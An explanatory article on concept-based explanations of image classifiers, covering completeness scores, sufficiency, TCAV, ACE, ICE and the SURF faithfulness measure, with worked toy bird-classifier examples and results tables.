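# Concise network explanations: finding a small set of concepts that accounts for a network's behaviour

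## What it means for a few concepts to explain a network

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a photograph and outputs a label, computing many thousands of intermediate numbers along the way. Anyone who has the network can read those numbers, but reading them does not explain why the network labelled a particular bird "waxwing". A concept-based explanation restates the computation in terms of properties that a person could recognise in the input, such as white wing stripes or a yellow belly. Researchers call these properties concepts, and an explanation is concise if it uses few of them.

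People can keep only a handful of things in mind at once, but explanations are not short by default. *Less is More* (Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues, 2024) works with attribution maps, which are images that show how much each pixel contributed to an output or to one neuron. ResNet-34, a mid-sized classifier, yields about 8,000 of these maps for a single photograph, and the paper's method reduces them to ten.

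### Encoder, head and concept

Most of this work starts by choosing an internal layer of the trained network to study and treating the network as two parts. The encoder h turns an input x into that layer's activations, which are a list of numbers. The head g turns the activations into the output, so the whole network is f(x) = g(h(x)).

Where to cut the network is a matter of judgement. In *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) start at the layer nearest the output and work backwards until the user is happy with the concepts, because late layers represent more abstract properties of larger image regions. A late cut also keeps the mathematics simple. If the cut comes after the last internal layer of a typical classifier, the head is a weighted sum of activations for each class, plus a constant. An earlier cut leaves nonlinear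 layers in the head, so the effect of one concept can depend on which others are present.

A concept has to correspond to something in the activations, and the simplest candidate is a single neuron, which is one number in the list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a neuron in a language model would clearly stand for "blue" if it were large at the word "blue", stayed near zero elsewhere, and shifted the output towards or away from blue things when someone changed it by hand. Many neurons instead respond strongly to several concepts that a person would see as unrelated, partly because a layer can represent more concepts than it has neurons.

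Most methods look for a direction rather than a single neuron. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one for each neuron in the layer. The concept's strength in an input is the sum of each neuron's activation multiplied by its weight. In a layer of three neurons with activations (5, 9, 0), the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) gives a strength of 3. The second neuron is the most active but has no effect on the result because its weight is 0. A single neuron is the special case where only one weight is nonzero.

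The linear representation hypothesis is that activations are roughly a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by its strength. Barez and colleagues find support for a weak version, in which some concepts behave this way, and substantial evidence against the strong version, in which all of them do. Some concepts need a subspace of several directions. *Capsule Lens* (2026) gives the examples of days of the week and months, whose representations form circles and so don't fit on a line.

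A network can also encode the same concept in more than one place. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) looks for the subspace that carries gender in the vectors that the language model BERT produces for short biographies. Two standard estimation methods found different subspaces, and a simple classifier could read gender from either one as well as it could from the full vector. Gender was still readable after removing the subspace found by ordinary logistic regression, but mostly not after removing the one found by LEACE, a method built for erasing concepts. A test that deletes a concept and measures the change in output could therefore make the concept look unimportant when the network does rely on it, because another copy remains.

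### One prediction, one class or the whole network

Explanations also differ in scope. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) describes a range from local explanations, which cover a single input, to global ones, which describe trends across the whole model or a subgroup of the data. The subgroup is usually a class, such as all the waxwings.

In a local explanation for a photograph of a great grey shrike, *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) lists "black mask across eyes" (+4.64), "gray body with white underparts" (+1.75), "white wingbars on gray wings" (+1.6) and two more concepts that contribute 0.3 or less. The other 273 concepts together add 0.0. The explanation therefore uses five of the network's 278 concepts, and the explanation for a different bird may use a different five. Both five and 278 are fair measures of conciseness,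 but they are not comparable, because the first counts concepts for one prediction and the second counts them for the whole network. The 53 concepts that Yeh and colleagues report for a classifier of fifty kinds of animal are a count for the whole network, like the 278.

A local explanation can be short because it only has to account for one input. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, object that local explanations of two images in the same class may contradict each other, and that a person has to go through many images by hand before concluding anything about the class. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, try to combine short explanations with conclusions about many images. They explain each image separately, then count how often each explanation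 recurs across a collection on which the network behaves alike, such as all the deer images it classifies correctly.

The shrike example comes from a concept bottleneck model, a network designed to pass its decision through a layer of concepts, so the concepts are part of the computation. According to Barez and colleagues, such a network is less accurate when the concepts leave out something the task needs, and variants that let extra information through regain the accuracy, but nobody can interpret that information. Post-hoc methods explain an existing network without changing it, but nothing guarantees that the explanation matches what the network computes, so someone has to check.

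### A toy bird classifier

Suppose the head of a small network reads four concepts, each worth 1 if present and 0 if absent:

score = 4 × (white wing stripes) + 3 × (crest) + 2 × (berries nearby) + 1 × (grey belly)

It outputs "waxwing" when the score is 6 or more. The weights are invented, but white wing stripes are a real mark of the Bohemian waxwing and one of the features in Kondapaneni and colleagues' bird images.

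A photograph with all four concepts scores 10. If we keep only the wing stripes and the crest and set the other two concepts to zero, the score is 7 and the network still predicts a waxwing. Those two concepts are therefore a sufficient set for this prediction. The wing stripes and grey belly are not a sufficient set, because they score only 5 and the prediction changes.

A sufficient set can contain concepts it doesn't need. Stripes, crest and berries together make 9, and the set is still sufficient without the berries. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one concept would make it insufficient. Stripes and crest form a minimal set, because neither is sufficient alone. A minimal set isn't always the smallest sufficient set, though. Crest, berries and grey belly add up to exactly 6, so removing any of them changes the output, but this set has three concepts when two would be enough.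 A procedure that removes concepts one at a time, and happens to remove the wing stripes first, will end with this larger set.

Canizales and colleagues use a stricter notion of sufficiency. Their set must preserve the prediction whichever of the other concepts are restored, not only when all of them are removed. This makes no difference in the toy example, where every weight is positive, but it does if we add a fifth concept, a hooked beak with weight −3. Stripes and crest alone score 7, the same as a bird with all five features, but restoring only the hooked beak lowers the score to 4.

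With n candidate concepts there are 2^n possible sets, which is 16 for the toy example, about a million for twenty concepts, and about nine quadrillion for the 53 concepts in the animal classifier. The hope is that at least one of these sets is small, makes sense to people, and is enough to recover the network's output.

### Why the three demands pull apart

Sometimes no small set of concepts can explain a network. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a network whose output depends on whether an odd or even number of concepts is present, where each concept is present independently half the time. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can predict the output no better than by tossing a coin. In the toy example, by contrast, ignoring the grey belly changes the output in only one of the sixteen possible combinations. We have to test which of the two a real network resembles, and the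 answer may differ from layer to layer.

A small set of concepts can recover a network's outputs without explaining them. In the toy, the direction with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 could count as a concept. Its strength is the score itself, so this one concept recovers every output perfectly, but a person learns nothing from it. The same can be done for any two-way classifier whose head is a weighted sum.

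Less contrived methods have a milder form of this problem. Principal component analysis picks the directions that reproduce the activations with the least squared error. Yeh and colleagues prove that, under assumptions they call extremely stringent, these directions are also best for recovering the output. But nothing in the procedure favours meaningful directions. In their test on synthetic images of simple shapes, two shapes both appeared in all ten of the image patches closest to one principal component, so a viewer can't tell which shape the component stands for.

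The opposite policy is to admit only concepts that people can name, which can leave some outputs unexplained. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that a network uses consistently but that have no natural human description. If an output depends on one of those, no set of nameable concepts will account for it. It is unclear how common such concepts are, and most research has looked at the ones people can readily understand.

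### Three meanings of completeness

Papers in this area use "completeness" for three different properties, so it is easy to mistakenly compare numbers that measure different things.

Yeh and colleagues call a set of concepts complete if the concept strengths alone are enough to recover the network's predictions, and their completeness score measures how well they do so. This is the sense of completeness that fits the problem of finding a small sufficient set, and it most deserves to be called simply "completeness".

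Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, distinguish it from what they call attribution completeness, which holds when the contributions of the concepts, plus a baseline, sum to the output. "Additive completeness" is a more descriptive term. With a baseline of zero, the contributions 4, 3, 2 and 1 are additively complete for the photograph that scores 10. Stripes and crest contribute only 7, so they are not additively complete, even though they are enough to recover the answer "waxwing". A correct sum does not show that the contributions are right, since assigning 5 points to the sky and 5 to a branch would also give 10.

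Many methods rebuild the activations from the concepts and feed the rebuilt version to the head. Kůr and colleagues point out that the concepts' contributions can then add up exactly to the rebuilt network's output even when that output differs from the original network's.

Kondapaneni and colleagues describe a trade-off between conciseness and completeness, but they measure the overlap between their attribution maps and outlines drawn around the features that bird experts use to tell species apart. This measure, expert coverage, does not take the network's output into account. If a field guide lists the toy example's wing stripes, crest and grey belly, an explanation with those three concepts has full expert coverage. But when a photograph shows only the stripes and some berries, the network scores it 6 and outputs "waxwing", while the explanation accounts for only 4 of the 6 and would have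 predicted something else. Kondapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained only on class labels need not use the experts' features.

### From labelled concepts to discovered ones

Much of this work follows the pattern set by TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), by Kim and colleagues. To test whether stripes affect whether a classifier recognises a zebra, a person collects pictures of striped things (some experiments used only 30, from an image search) and random pictures. The encoder turns both groups into activations, and a linear classifier learns to separate them. The concept's direction v is the vector perpendicular to the boundary, pointing to the striped side.

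The next step is to test whether moving each zebra photograph's activations slightly along v raises the zebra score. The directional derivative ∇g(h(x)) · v measures this, where g is the head's score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which this derivative is positive. Even a random set of pictures gives some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training with fresh random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep only concepts whose scores differ reliably from 0.5.

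The TCAV score measures the effect of one concept at a time on a class, so it does not show whether several concepts together are enough. In the toy example, if each concept has its own neuron, all four weights are positive and all four concepts, including grey belly, get the maximum TCAV score of 1, because the score depends on the sign of the effect and not its size. Yeh and colleagues make the general point that ten concepts with high TCAV scores may still be far from enough to account for the predictions.

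TCAV also depends on a person thinking of the right concept beforehand, which leaves room for confirmation bias. ACE, an early automatic method, removed that step by cutting images into segments and grouping similar ones into candidate concepts, though it still ranked the candidates by TCAV score. Yeh and colleagues instead learned the concept directions, using one training term to favour directions from which the head could recover the right label and another to keep each concept coherent. Later methods such as ICE and CRAFT learn a set of parts from which they can rebuild the activations, and Kůr and colleagues fit these methods into a common scheme with sparse autoencoders. Concepts found in these ways have no names, so a person has to look at example images and decide what each one is. Canizales and colleagues go back to named concepts but don't use labelled pictures. They write captions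 that mention a concept, such as a harbour, and take its direction from CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same space.

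## How to measure how much a set of concepts accounts for

The natural test of a set of concepts, whether a person chose them or an algorithm found them, is to discard everything else and measure how well the concepts alone recover the network's outputs. The tester must choose how to turn concept strengths back into an output and which outputs to compare. Depending on these choices, the same concepts can score 9% or 100%.

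### The completeness score

Yeh and colleagues first set any concept strength below a threshold to zero, because a weak match shows only that the concept is absent. A decoder, which is any function that turns concept strengths back into activations, then produces a substitute for the original activations. The network's own head turns the substitute into a prediction. The completeness score is

completeness = (best accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the network − chance)

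"Best" means the highest accuracy that any decoder can reach, and chance is the accuracy of random guessing. If the network labels 90% of photographs correctly, the best decoder 82% and random guessing 10%, the completeness is (0.82 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.90. Subtracting chance matters most when there are few classes. In a two-way task where the network is 90% accurate, useless concepts still give 50% accuracy. Their completeness is 0, but without the subtraction it would be 0.50 / 0.90 ≈ 0.56.

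Nobody can try every decoder, so Yeh and colleagues train one, a small neural network with 500 hidden units, and use its accuracy. If the training goes badly, the score comes out too low. They keep the original head fixed so that the score still depends on the network under study. A new classifier trained on the concept strengths might learn a different way to predict the right label. For a classifier of film reviews with 90% accuracy, they report a completeness of 0.97 from four concepts for the whole network. If guessing gets 50%, the concepts alone give about 89% accuracy.

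The formula uses accuracy measured against the true labels, not the network's predictions. In the example with 90% and 82%, completeness is 0.90, but the network and its concept-based substitute could agree on as many as 92% of the photographs or as few as 72%, depending on whether they make the same mistakes. Explaining the network's errors as well as its successes therefore requires measuring agreement with the network directly.

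Yeh and colleagues' XOR network, which computes whether the number of concepts present is odd or even, shows why the score has to apply to a whole set. A decoder given all the concepts can always get the answer right, so completeness is 1. If one is missing, the decoder's best guess is right half the time, so completeness is (0.5 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0. With ten concepts, any nine of them score 0, the same as none, although the network uses all ten. A low completeness score therefore doesn't show that the concepts are irrelevant, and in a search that adds one concept at a time, the score wouldn't improve until the last one was added.

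### From rebuilt activations to rebuilt outputs

Many methods for finding concepts don't use the network's outputs. They learn concepts from which a decoder can rebuild the activations, on the assumption that these concepts will also account for the outputs. Kůr and colleagues work out when this assumption is justified.

Write E for the function that turns activations into concept strengths, and D for the decoder. The original network computes g(h(x)), and the rebuilt network computes g(D(E(h(x)))). There are three errors to compare, each of them a root mean square over the images:

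- Reconstruction error is the difference between the activations h(x) and the rebuilt activations D(E(h(x))).
- Fidelity error is the difference between the output of the original network and the output of the rebuilt one.
- Model completeness error is the smallest difference from the original output that any function of the concept strengths can achieve.

They are related by a chain of inequalities:

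model completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The first inequality holds whether or not the head is smooth. Decoding the concepts and applying the original head is one way to get from concept strengths to an output, so the best way must do at least as well.

The second inequality requires that the head never amplifies a difference in activations by more than a fixed factor L. This is the Lipschitz condition, ‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ L‖z − z′‖ for any two activations z and z′. If z is the original activation for an image and z′ is the rebuilt one, the left side is the output error and the right side is L times the activation error. Squaring both sides, averaging over the images and taking the square root gives the second inequality. If the reconstruction is exact, the outputs are identical and the condition isn't needed.

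In the toy bird classifier, L is √(4² + 3² + 2² + 1²), or about 5.5. If the decoder loses the grey belly from a photograph that has one, the activations and the score are both wrong by 1. If it loses the wing stripes instead, the activations are still wrong by 1, but the score is wrong by 4. An activation error of size 1 makes the score wrong by the full 5.5 only if it points exactly along the head's weights. For a head with several layers, multiplying the layers' factors gives a valid L, but it may be far larger than necessary.

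The implications in this chain don't hold in reverse. Suppose the toy network had another neuron for blue sky, with weight 0 in the head. A decoder that always reconstructed that neuron incorrectly would have a large reconstruction error but no fidelity error. If a decoder instead swapped the wing stripes and the crest, a bird with only wing stripes would score 3 instead of 4, which is a fidelity error. But the model completeness error would be zero, because a function that swapped them back would recover the correct score from the concept strengths. Poor reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are insufficient.

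Kůr and colleagues measured how tight the inequalities are on ResNet-50, a common image classifier, using five ways of finding concepts and 5, 25 or 50 concepts for the whole network. The fidelity error was about a quarter of L times the reconstruction error just before the final layer, and about a tenth one stage earlier. Most of the reconstruction error was in directions that have little effect on the head's output, and at the earlier cut some of it also cancelled out when the head averaged over positions in the image. Replacing the decoder and head with functions fitted to the concept strengths reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9%. This suggests that the decoder was not the main problem, but it doesn't prove that the concepts lack the remaining information, because a better function might exist.

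### Contributions that add up to the wrong total

An explanation usually also gives each concept a contribution to the score. Kůr and colleagues call the difference between the network's output and the sum of these contributions (plus a baseline) the attribution error, and they split it into two parts:

attribution error ≤ fidelity error + additivity error

The additivity error is the difference between the sum of the concepts' contributions and the output of the rebuilt network. It arises when concepts interact. Suppose a network outputs a score of 5 for a bird with both wing stripes and a crest, and 0 otherwise. Adding either concept alone to an empty input leaves the score at 0, so the contributions sum to 0. Removing either concept alone from the full input lowers the score by 5, so the contributions measured this way sum to 10. Both sums differ from the network's output of 5.

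If the decoder and head together amount to a weighted sum plus a constant, concepts don't interact and the additivity error is zero. A concept's contribution is then the same whether it is measured by adding the concept, removing it, or multiplying its strength by the gradient of the output. In the ResNet-50 experiment, the four methods with linear decoders had additivity errors below 0.00002. The contributions therefore summed almost exactly to the rebuilt network's score for the predicted class, but that score was off by about 6. With a nonlinear decoder, the additivity error reached 3.5 when Kůr and colleagues added concepts one at a time and 4.5 when they removed them. Their theoretical upper limit for that case was in the thousands, too high to be useful in practice.

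### Deleting and inserting concepts

Other tests change the concepts and measure the effect on the output. *FACE* (2025), a paper on extracting concepts, defines two of them. In concept deletion, the experimenter removes concepts from the activations in order of importance and records the accuracy after each step. In concept insertion, the experimenter starts from a blank representation and adds the concepts back. If the explanation has identified the important concepts, accuracy should fall quickly during deletion and recover quickly during insertion.

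For a bird with all four features of the toy classifier, deleting concepts from the largest weight to the smallest gives scores of 10, 6, 3, 1 and 0, and the network stops predicting "waxwing" after the second deletion. In the opposite order, the scores are 10, 9, 7, 4 and 0, and the prediction lasts until the third deletion. Researchers summarise the whole curve by an area, but not always the same one. *FACE* uses the area over the accuracy curve for deletion, so higher is better, while *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) reports deletion scores for which lower is better.

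The tests can compare ways of ranking the same concepts. *CRAFT* (2022) used half a million image evaluations to compare ranking by TCAV score with ranking by Sobol importance, which measures how much of the variation in the output comes from each concept. Sobol importance did better on both tests. The choice of ranking method matters less at the last internal layer, where contributions add up and the best order is from largest to smallest. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* proves that four common importance rules all give the best possible deletion and insertion scores at this layer.

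A result needs a comparison with randomly chosen concepts, because these can also preserve much of a network's accuracy. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), accuracy was 79.16% with only the three most important concepts for each prediction, and 54.91% with three random concepts that had positive contributions. Removing concepts produced a larger gap, with accuracy falling to 12.87% without the top three and to 47.80% without three random ones.

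Some scores can also fall outside the expected range. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that a subset of concepts can give a class a higher score than the full set does, and that removing concepts can change the score by more than its original size. Both happen in the toy classifier with the hooked beak (weight −3), where a bird with all five features scores 7. Keeping only the four positive concepts raises the score to 10, and removing them lowers it to −3, a drop of 10.

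The keeping test and the removal test can even favour opposite explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for explanations that select input features, and the same can happen with concepts. Suppose a network outputs "waxwing" if it detects wing stripes and a crest, or if it detects berries and a grey belly, and a photograph shows all four. Keeping only stripes and crest preserves the prediction, but removing them doesn't change it, because the other pair is enough. Keeping only stripes and berries loses the prediction, and so does removing them, because each pair is incomplete either way. The keeping test therefore favours stripes and crest, while the removal test favours stripes and berries. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of test needs to be justified by how people will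 use the explanation. The keeping test is the relevant one for finding a sufficient set.

### Activations the network never meets

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion tests altogether, for two reasons.

Nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. Researchers have painted the relevant pixels grey, filled them in with plausible background, masked them, set network weights to zero, and set concept strengths to zero. Any of these methods may leave part of the concept behind or damage another concept.

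Their other reason is that deletion can produce activations that no real image would. Deleting "wing" but leaving "white wing stripes" gives the head a combination that never occurred in training, so its output may be poor evidence of how it handles real birds. Kumar and Ahuja cite work on input features in which researchers altered a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs so that tests using those inputs would miss its reliance on undesirable features.

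Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example of how easily an intervention can produce unnatural activations. Suppose the natural activations for a class fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of a point at the right edge with the vertical coordinate of a point at the top edge gives a point √2 × r from the centre, which is outside the disc. They also found shifts away from natural activations with three commonly used methods, one of which only rebuilt activations with a sparse autoencoder. So tests that rebuild activations without deleting anything can also cause these shifts.

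Unnatural activations don't always invalidate a test. Grant and colleagues call a shift harmless if the later layers don't respond to it, and pernicious if it activates pathways that natural inputs leave inactive. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tried to tell these cases apart by planting such pathways in four language models. Measuring the distance from natural activations didn't help. On a task about gendered pronouns, it was worse than guessing at identifying the interventions that had worked through a planted pathway. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of relying on unnatural activity in individual neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model, the figure was about 30% for one type of optimised intervention on a grammar task. These figures may be too low, because Liu and Chen's detector is unreliable when every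 neuron stays within its normal range. The experiments also swapped activations in language models rather than deleting concepts, so it remains unknown how often deletion gives misleading results in image classifiers.

The objection is weakest at the last internal layer, because the head that follows it is a weighted sum. A weighted sum treats unusual activations the same way as ordinary ones and has no hidden pathways to activate, so setting a concept to zero changes the class score by exactly that concept's contribution. An image with pixels painted grey, by contrast, has to pass through the entire network.

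### A surrogate with nothing to train

Kumar and Ahuja prefer to compare the network's output with that of a surrogate, a rule for calculating a prediction from the explanation, without changing the activations. They argue that the surrogate should be as simple as possible because it stands for the reasoning a reader has to do. If getting from "wing stripes and crest" to "waxwing" takes a neural network with a million parameters, the reader still doesn't know how the concepts lead to the prediction. A surrogate should also use everything in the explanation, including the importance of each concept, and reproduce the scores of all the classes, not only the top one.

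The trained decoder of Yeh and colleagues meets none of the three criteria. It has its own parameters, it doesn't use the importances, and the completeness score depends only on which class gets the highest score. A trainable decoder can also give bad concepts a high completeness score. The strengths of a hundred random directions may contain enough information to tell the classes apart, and the decoder can learn to extract it. The completeness score then reflects what the decoder has learned as well as what the concepts explain.

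Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, SURF, uses a linear surrogate:

score for class i = sum over concepts k of (importance of k for class i) × (strength of k)

The last step adds the network's constant for the class. The formula has the same form as the network's last layer and needs no training. Two errors are reported. The score error is the average absolute difference between the network's class scores and the surrogate's. The probability error converts both sets of scores into probabilities and takes half the sum of their absolute differences, so it runs from 0 to 1. If the network gives 0.7 to waxwing, 0.2 to shrike and 0.1 to starling, and the surrogate gives 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the probability error is 0.1. The probability error emphasises the winning class, while the score error weights every class equally, so each can reveal errors that the other misses.

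To check the measure, Kumar and Ahuja constructed explanations whose quality they knew in advance, for a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 101 classes. The perfect explanation has one concept per class, whose direction and importance come from the network's final weights. The second has the same directions but random importances, and the third has random directions and importances. A sound measure should give worse results from left to right in this table. Each cell gives the share of images on which the surrogate picks the same class as the network, followed by the probability error.

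| Surrogate | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained decoder, cross-entropy loss | 9.0%, 0.865 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 97.6%, 0.125 |
| Trained decoder, absolute-error loss | 6.1%, 0.883 | 6.1%, 0.883 | 6.1%, 0.883 |
| Rebuilt activations, original head (ICE) | 100%, 0 | 100%, 0 | 3.3%, 0.882 |
| Linear surrogate (SURF) | 100%, 0 | 97.5%, 0.862 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

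The trained decoder with cross-entropy loss, the kind that Yeh and colleagues used, matched the network on 97.6% of images when the explanation was random but only 9.0% when it was perfect. The low figure must be a failure of training, because the concept strengths in the perfect explanation are the network's own class scores up to scale and a constant. It is therefore evidence against relying on one trained decoder, not against the definition of completeness, which uses the best possible decoder. The high figure is more worrying, although it didn't appear with the other training loss, and the class scores behind it were very wrong.

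ICE's method of rebuilding activations detects random concepts but not random importances, because it never uses the importances. Only the linear surrogate gets worse at each step. Agreement on the top class can mean little, however. With random importances, the surrogate picks the right class 97.5% of the time, even though its probabilities are almost as far off as those of a completely random explanation.

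An explanation can pass this check without being useful. The explanation that scores perfectly has one direction per class that just reproduces the class score, like the toy direction with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend a separate test of interpretability alongside their measure.

### How existing methods score

Kumar and Ahuja used this measure to compare seven methods for discovering concepts on the same 101-class network. Most of the methods found five concepts per class. The sparse autoencoder found 505 for the whole network, the same total, and used five at a time. CDISCO takes its directions from a singular value decomposition, which is related to principal component analysis. MCD and HU-MCD treat a subspace of several directions as a single concept. ConceptSHAP is Yeh and colleagues' method. The last row repeats the random explanation from the check above.

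| Method | Score error | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| Random explanation | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Four of the seven have a larger score error than the random explanation. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that this is because most of the methods learn a class's concepts only from images of that class, and most have no training term for reproducing the class scores. When concepts for "waxwing" are learned only from waxwing images, they represent a photograph of a piano poorly, so the surrogate gets the waxwing score wrong for that photograph.

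The results on other tasks were mixed. A sparse autoencoder's estimates of people's ages from photographs differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's differed by 32.6 years. MCD did best on attributes of faces. On two other image classifiers, the sparse autoencoder again had the lowest score error, but it picked the network's top class only 62% and 72% of the time, less often than MCD did.

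The poor results are partly due to how the surrogate uses the importances. CRAFT's importances are sensitivities and ConceptSHAP's are shares of the completeness score. Neither kind is meant to be multiplied by concept strengths, so a large score error is expected. For MCD, Kumar and Ahuja set the importances from the network's final weights, which suits their surrogate. They also set to zero the leftover part of MCD's representation, which nobody can interpret but which would have made the reconstruction exact. The comparison is therefore a fair test of whether a reader could calculate the output from the numbers shown, but a less fair test of the concepts themselves, since ICE's concepts, for instance, might do better with different importances.

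How serious the errors are also depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants to know whether a few concepts preserve the label "waxwing" may not care if the explanation gets the score for "piano" wrong. Five of the seven methods picked the same top class as the network on more than 90% of images. But the explanation with random importances did so on 97.5%, so this level of agreement is easy to reach.

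### Choosing the number of concepts

Researchers have mostly set the number of concepts by habit, using 10 per class in ICE and 25 in ACE and CRAFT. Kumar and Ahuja propose fitting a method with more and more concepts, plotting the two SURF errors, and stopping where the curves flatten. After that, extra concepts make the explanation longer without making it much more faithful.

The rule works only if the errors fall steadily, which in the experiment happened only for MCD and HU-MCD. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. The other four methods barely improved, or got worse on at least one of the errors. The errors can also level off while they are still large, so the rule can select a number of concepts at which the explanation is still poor. HU-MCD had earlier done better than MCD on a deletion test, but the curves corrected that finding by showing that HU-MCD was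 more faithful only when both used few concepts.

### What a linear surrogate at the last layer cannot test

Kumar and Ahuja state that SURF applies only to the final layer. In earlier layers the concepts can interact, and a weighted sum can't represent their interactions. If Yeh and colleagues' odd-or-even example occurred in an intermediate layer, the full set of concepts would have a completeness of 1, but SURF would count it as unfaithful because no choice of importances would let a linear surrogate reproduce the output.

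Restricting the test to the final layer avoids this problem but leaves out most of the network. The earlier layers have already turned pixels into features that a weighted sum can separate. A low SURF error shows that the explanation matches the last step of the calculation, but not how the network detected the wing stripes, or whether the direction named "white wing stripes" responds to stripes rather than to something that usually appears with them.

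A surrogate can also match the outputs while relying on the wrong concept. Suppose the toy network has a snow neuron with weight 0 in the head, and in the test photographs all the crested birds, and no others, are standing in snow. An explanation that gives the crest's 3 points to snow would match the network on every photograph. Deleting snow from the activations would expose the mistake, because the network's score wouldn't change, and so would testing a photograph of a crested bird without snow.

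## Finding candidate concepts in a network's activations

Most methods that find concepts without labels start from a table of activations A, with a row for each piece of an image and a column for each neuron. They look for a list of directions D, called a dictionary, and a table of concept strengths Z whose product ZD is close to A. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) treats clustering, factorisation and sparse autoencoders as versions of this problem. All of them minimise the squared error ‖A − ZD‖², but they differ in which strengths and directions they allow.

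### Clustering image segments

The most restrictive option is to allow each piece of an image only one concept, as ACE does in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019). The user supplies a trained classifier and some images of one class (50 in the experiments). ACE cuts each image into 15, then 50, then 80 segments, so the pieces range from whole objects to patches of texture. It enlarges each segment to the network's input size, fills the space around it with grey, and records the activations at a late layer. K-means clustering then sorts the segments into 25 groups, minimising the squared distance between each segment's activations and the centre of its group.

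ACE keeps the 40 segments nearest to each group's centre and drops groups that are too small or come from too few images. This would remove, for example, a patch of grass that appears in only one photograph of a police van. ACE then outputs the remaining groups for the class, ranked by TCAV score. The user sets the initial number of groups, and the pruning lowers it.

The groups made sense to people. Thirty participants could pick the odd one out of six images 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts labelled by hand. Surprisingly, the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they inspected. They also pasted segments from each class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still recognised more than 80% of these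 images, so the arrangement of the parts hardly mattered for those classes.

ACE sometimes returns the same concept several times. For one class it found wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate concepts with similar scores. It also puts each segment into a single group, even if the segment shows both wing stripes and a crest. The grey filling around each segment produces inputs unlike any real photograph.

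### Factorising the activations

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduced ICE, which replaces the clustering in ACE with non-negative matrix factorisation. This lets one piece of an image contain several concepts in different amounts. The user supplies images of one class and chooses the number of concepts. The encoder gives a list of activations for each position in each image, and ICE stacks these lists into a table V. It then fits strengths S and directions P to minimise the error in V ≈ SP, with no negative numbers in either, so concepts can add to each other but not cancel out.

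Suppose a layer has three neurons, and four patches of bird photographs give these activations:

| Patch | Activations | Strength of stripes | Strength of crest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 3) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | (2, 2, 3) | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | (4, 3, 3) | 2 | 1 |

Two directions, (2, 1, 0) for stripes and (0, 1, 3) for the crest, rebuild the table exactly. In patch 4, only the stripes direction affects the first neuron, so the strength of stripes must be 4 / 2 = 2. Only the crest direction affects the third neuron, so the strength of the crest must be 3 / 3 = 1. These strengths give 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 for the second neuron, which matches the table.

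In practice nobody knows the directions beforehand, so the algorithm starts from a guess. It finds the best strengths for those directions, then the best directions for those strengths, and repeats until the error stops falling. This reaches a solution that small changes can't improve, but a different starting guess might lead to a better one.

K-means with two groups does worse on the same four patches. The lowest-error grouping puts patch 1 with patch 2 and patch 3 with patch 4, because k-means groups patches by distance and the first two both have weak activations. The patch with only stripes and the patch with only a crest therefore become examples of the same "concept". The total squared error is 9, compared with 0 for the factorisation.

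ICE also calculates how much each concept matters to the class. If the final layer's weights for "waxwing" are (1, 2, ⅓), the stripes direction has importance 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, and the crest direction has importance 2 × 1 + ⅓ × 3 = 3, as in the toy classifier. If the four patches make up one image, the average strengths are 1 for stripes and 0.75 for the crest. The waxwing score is then 4 × 1 + 3 × 0.75 = 6.25, which is exactly what the network would compute from the average activations.

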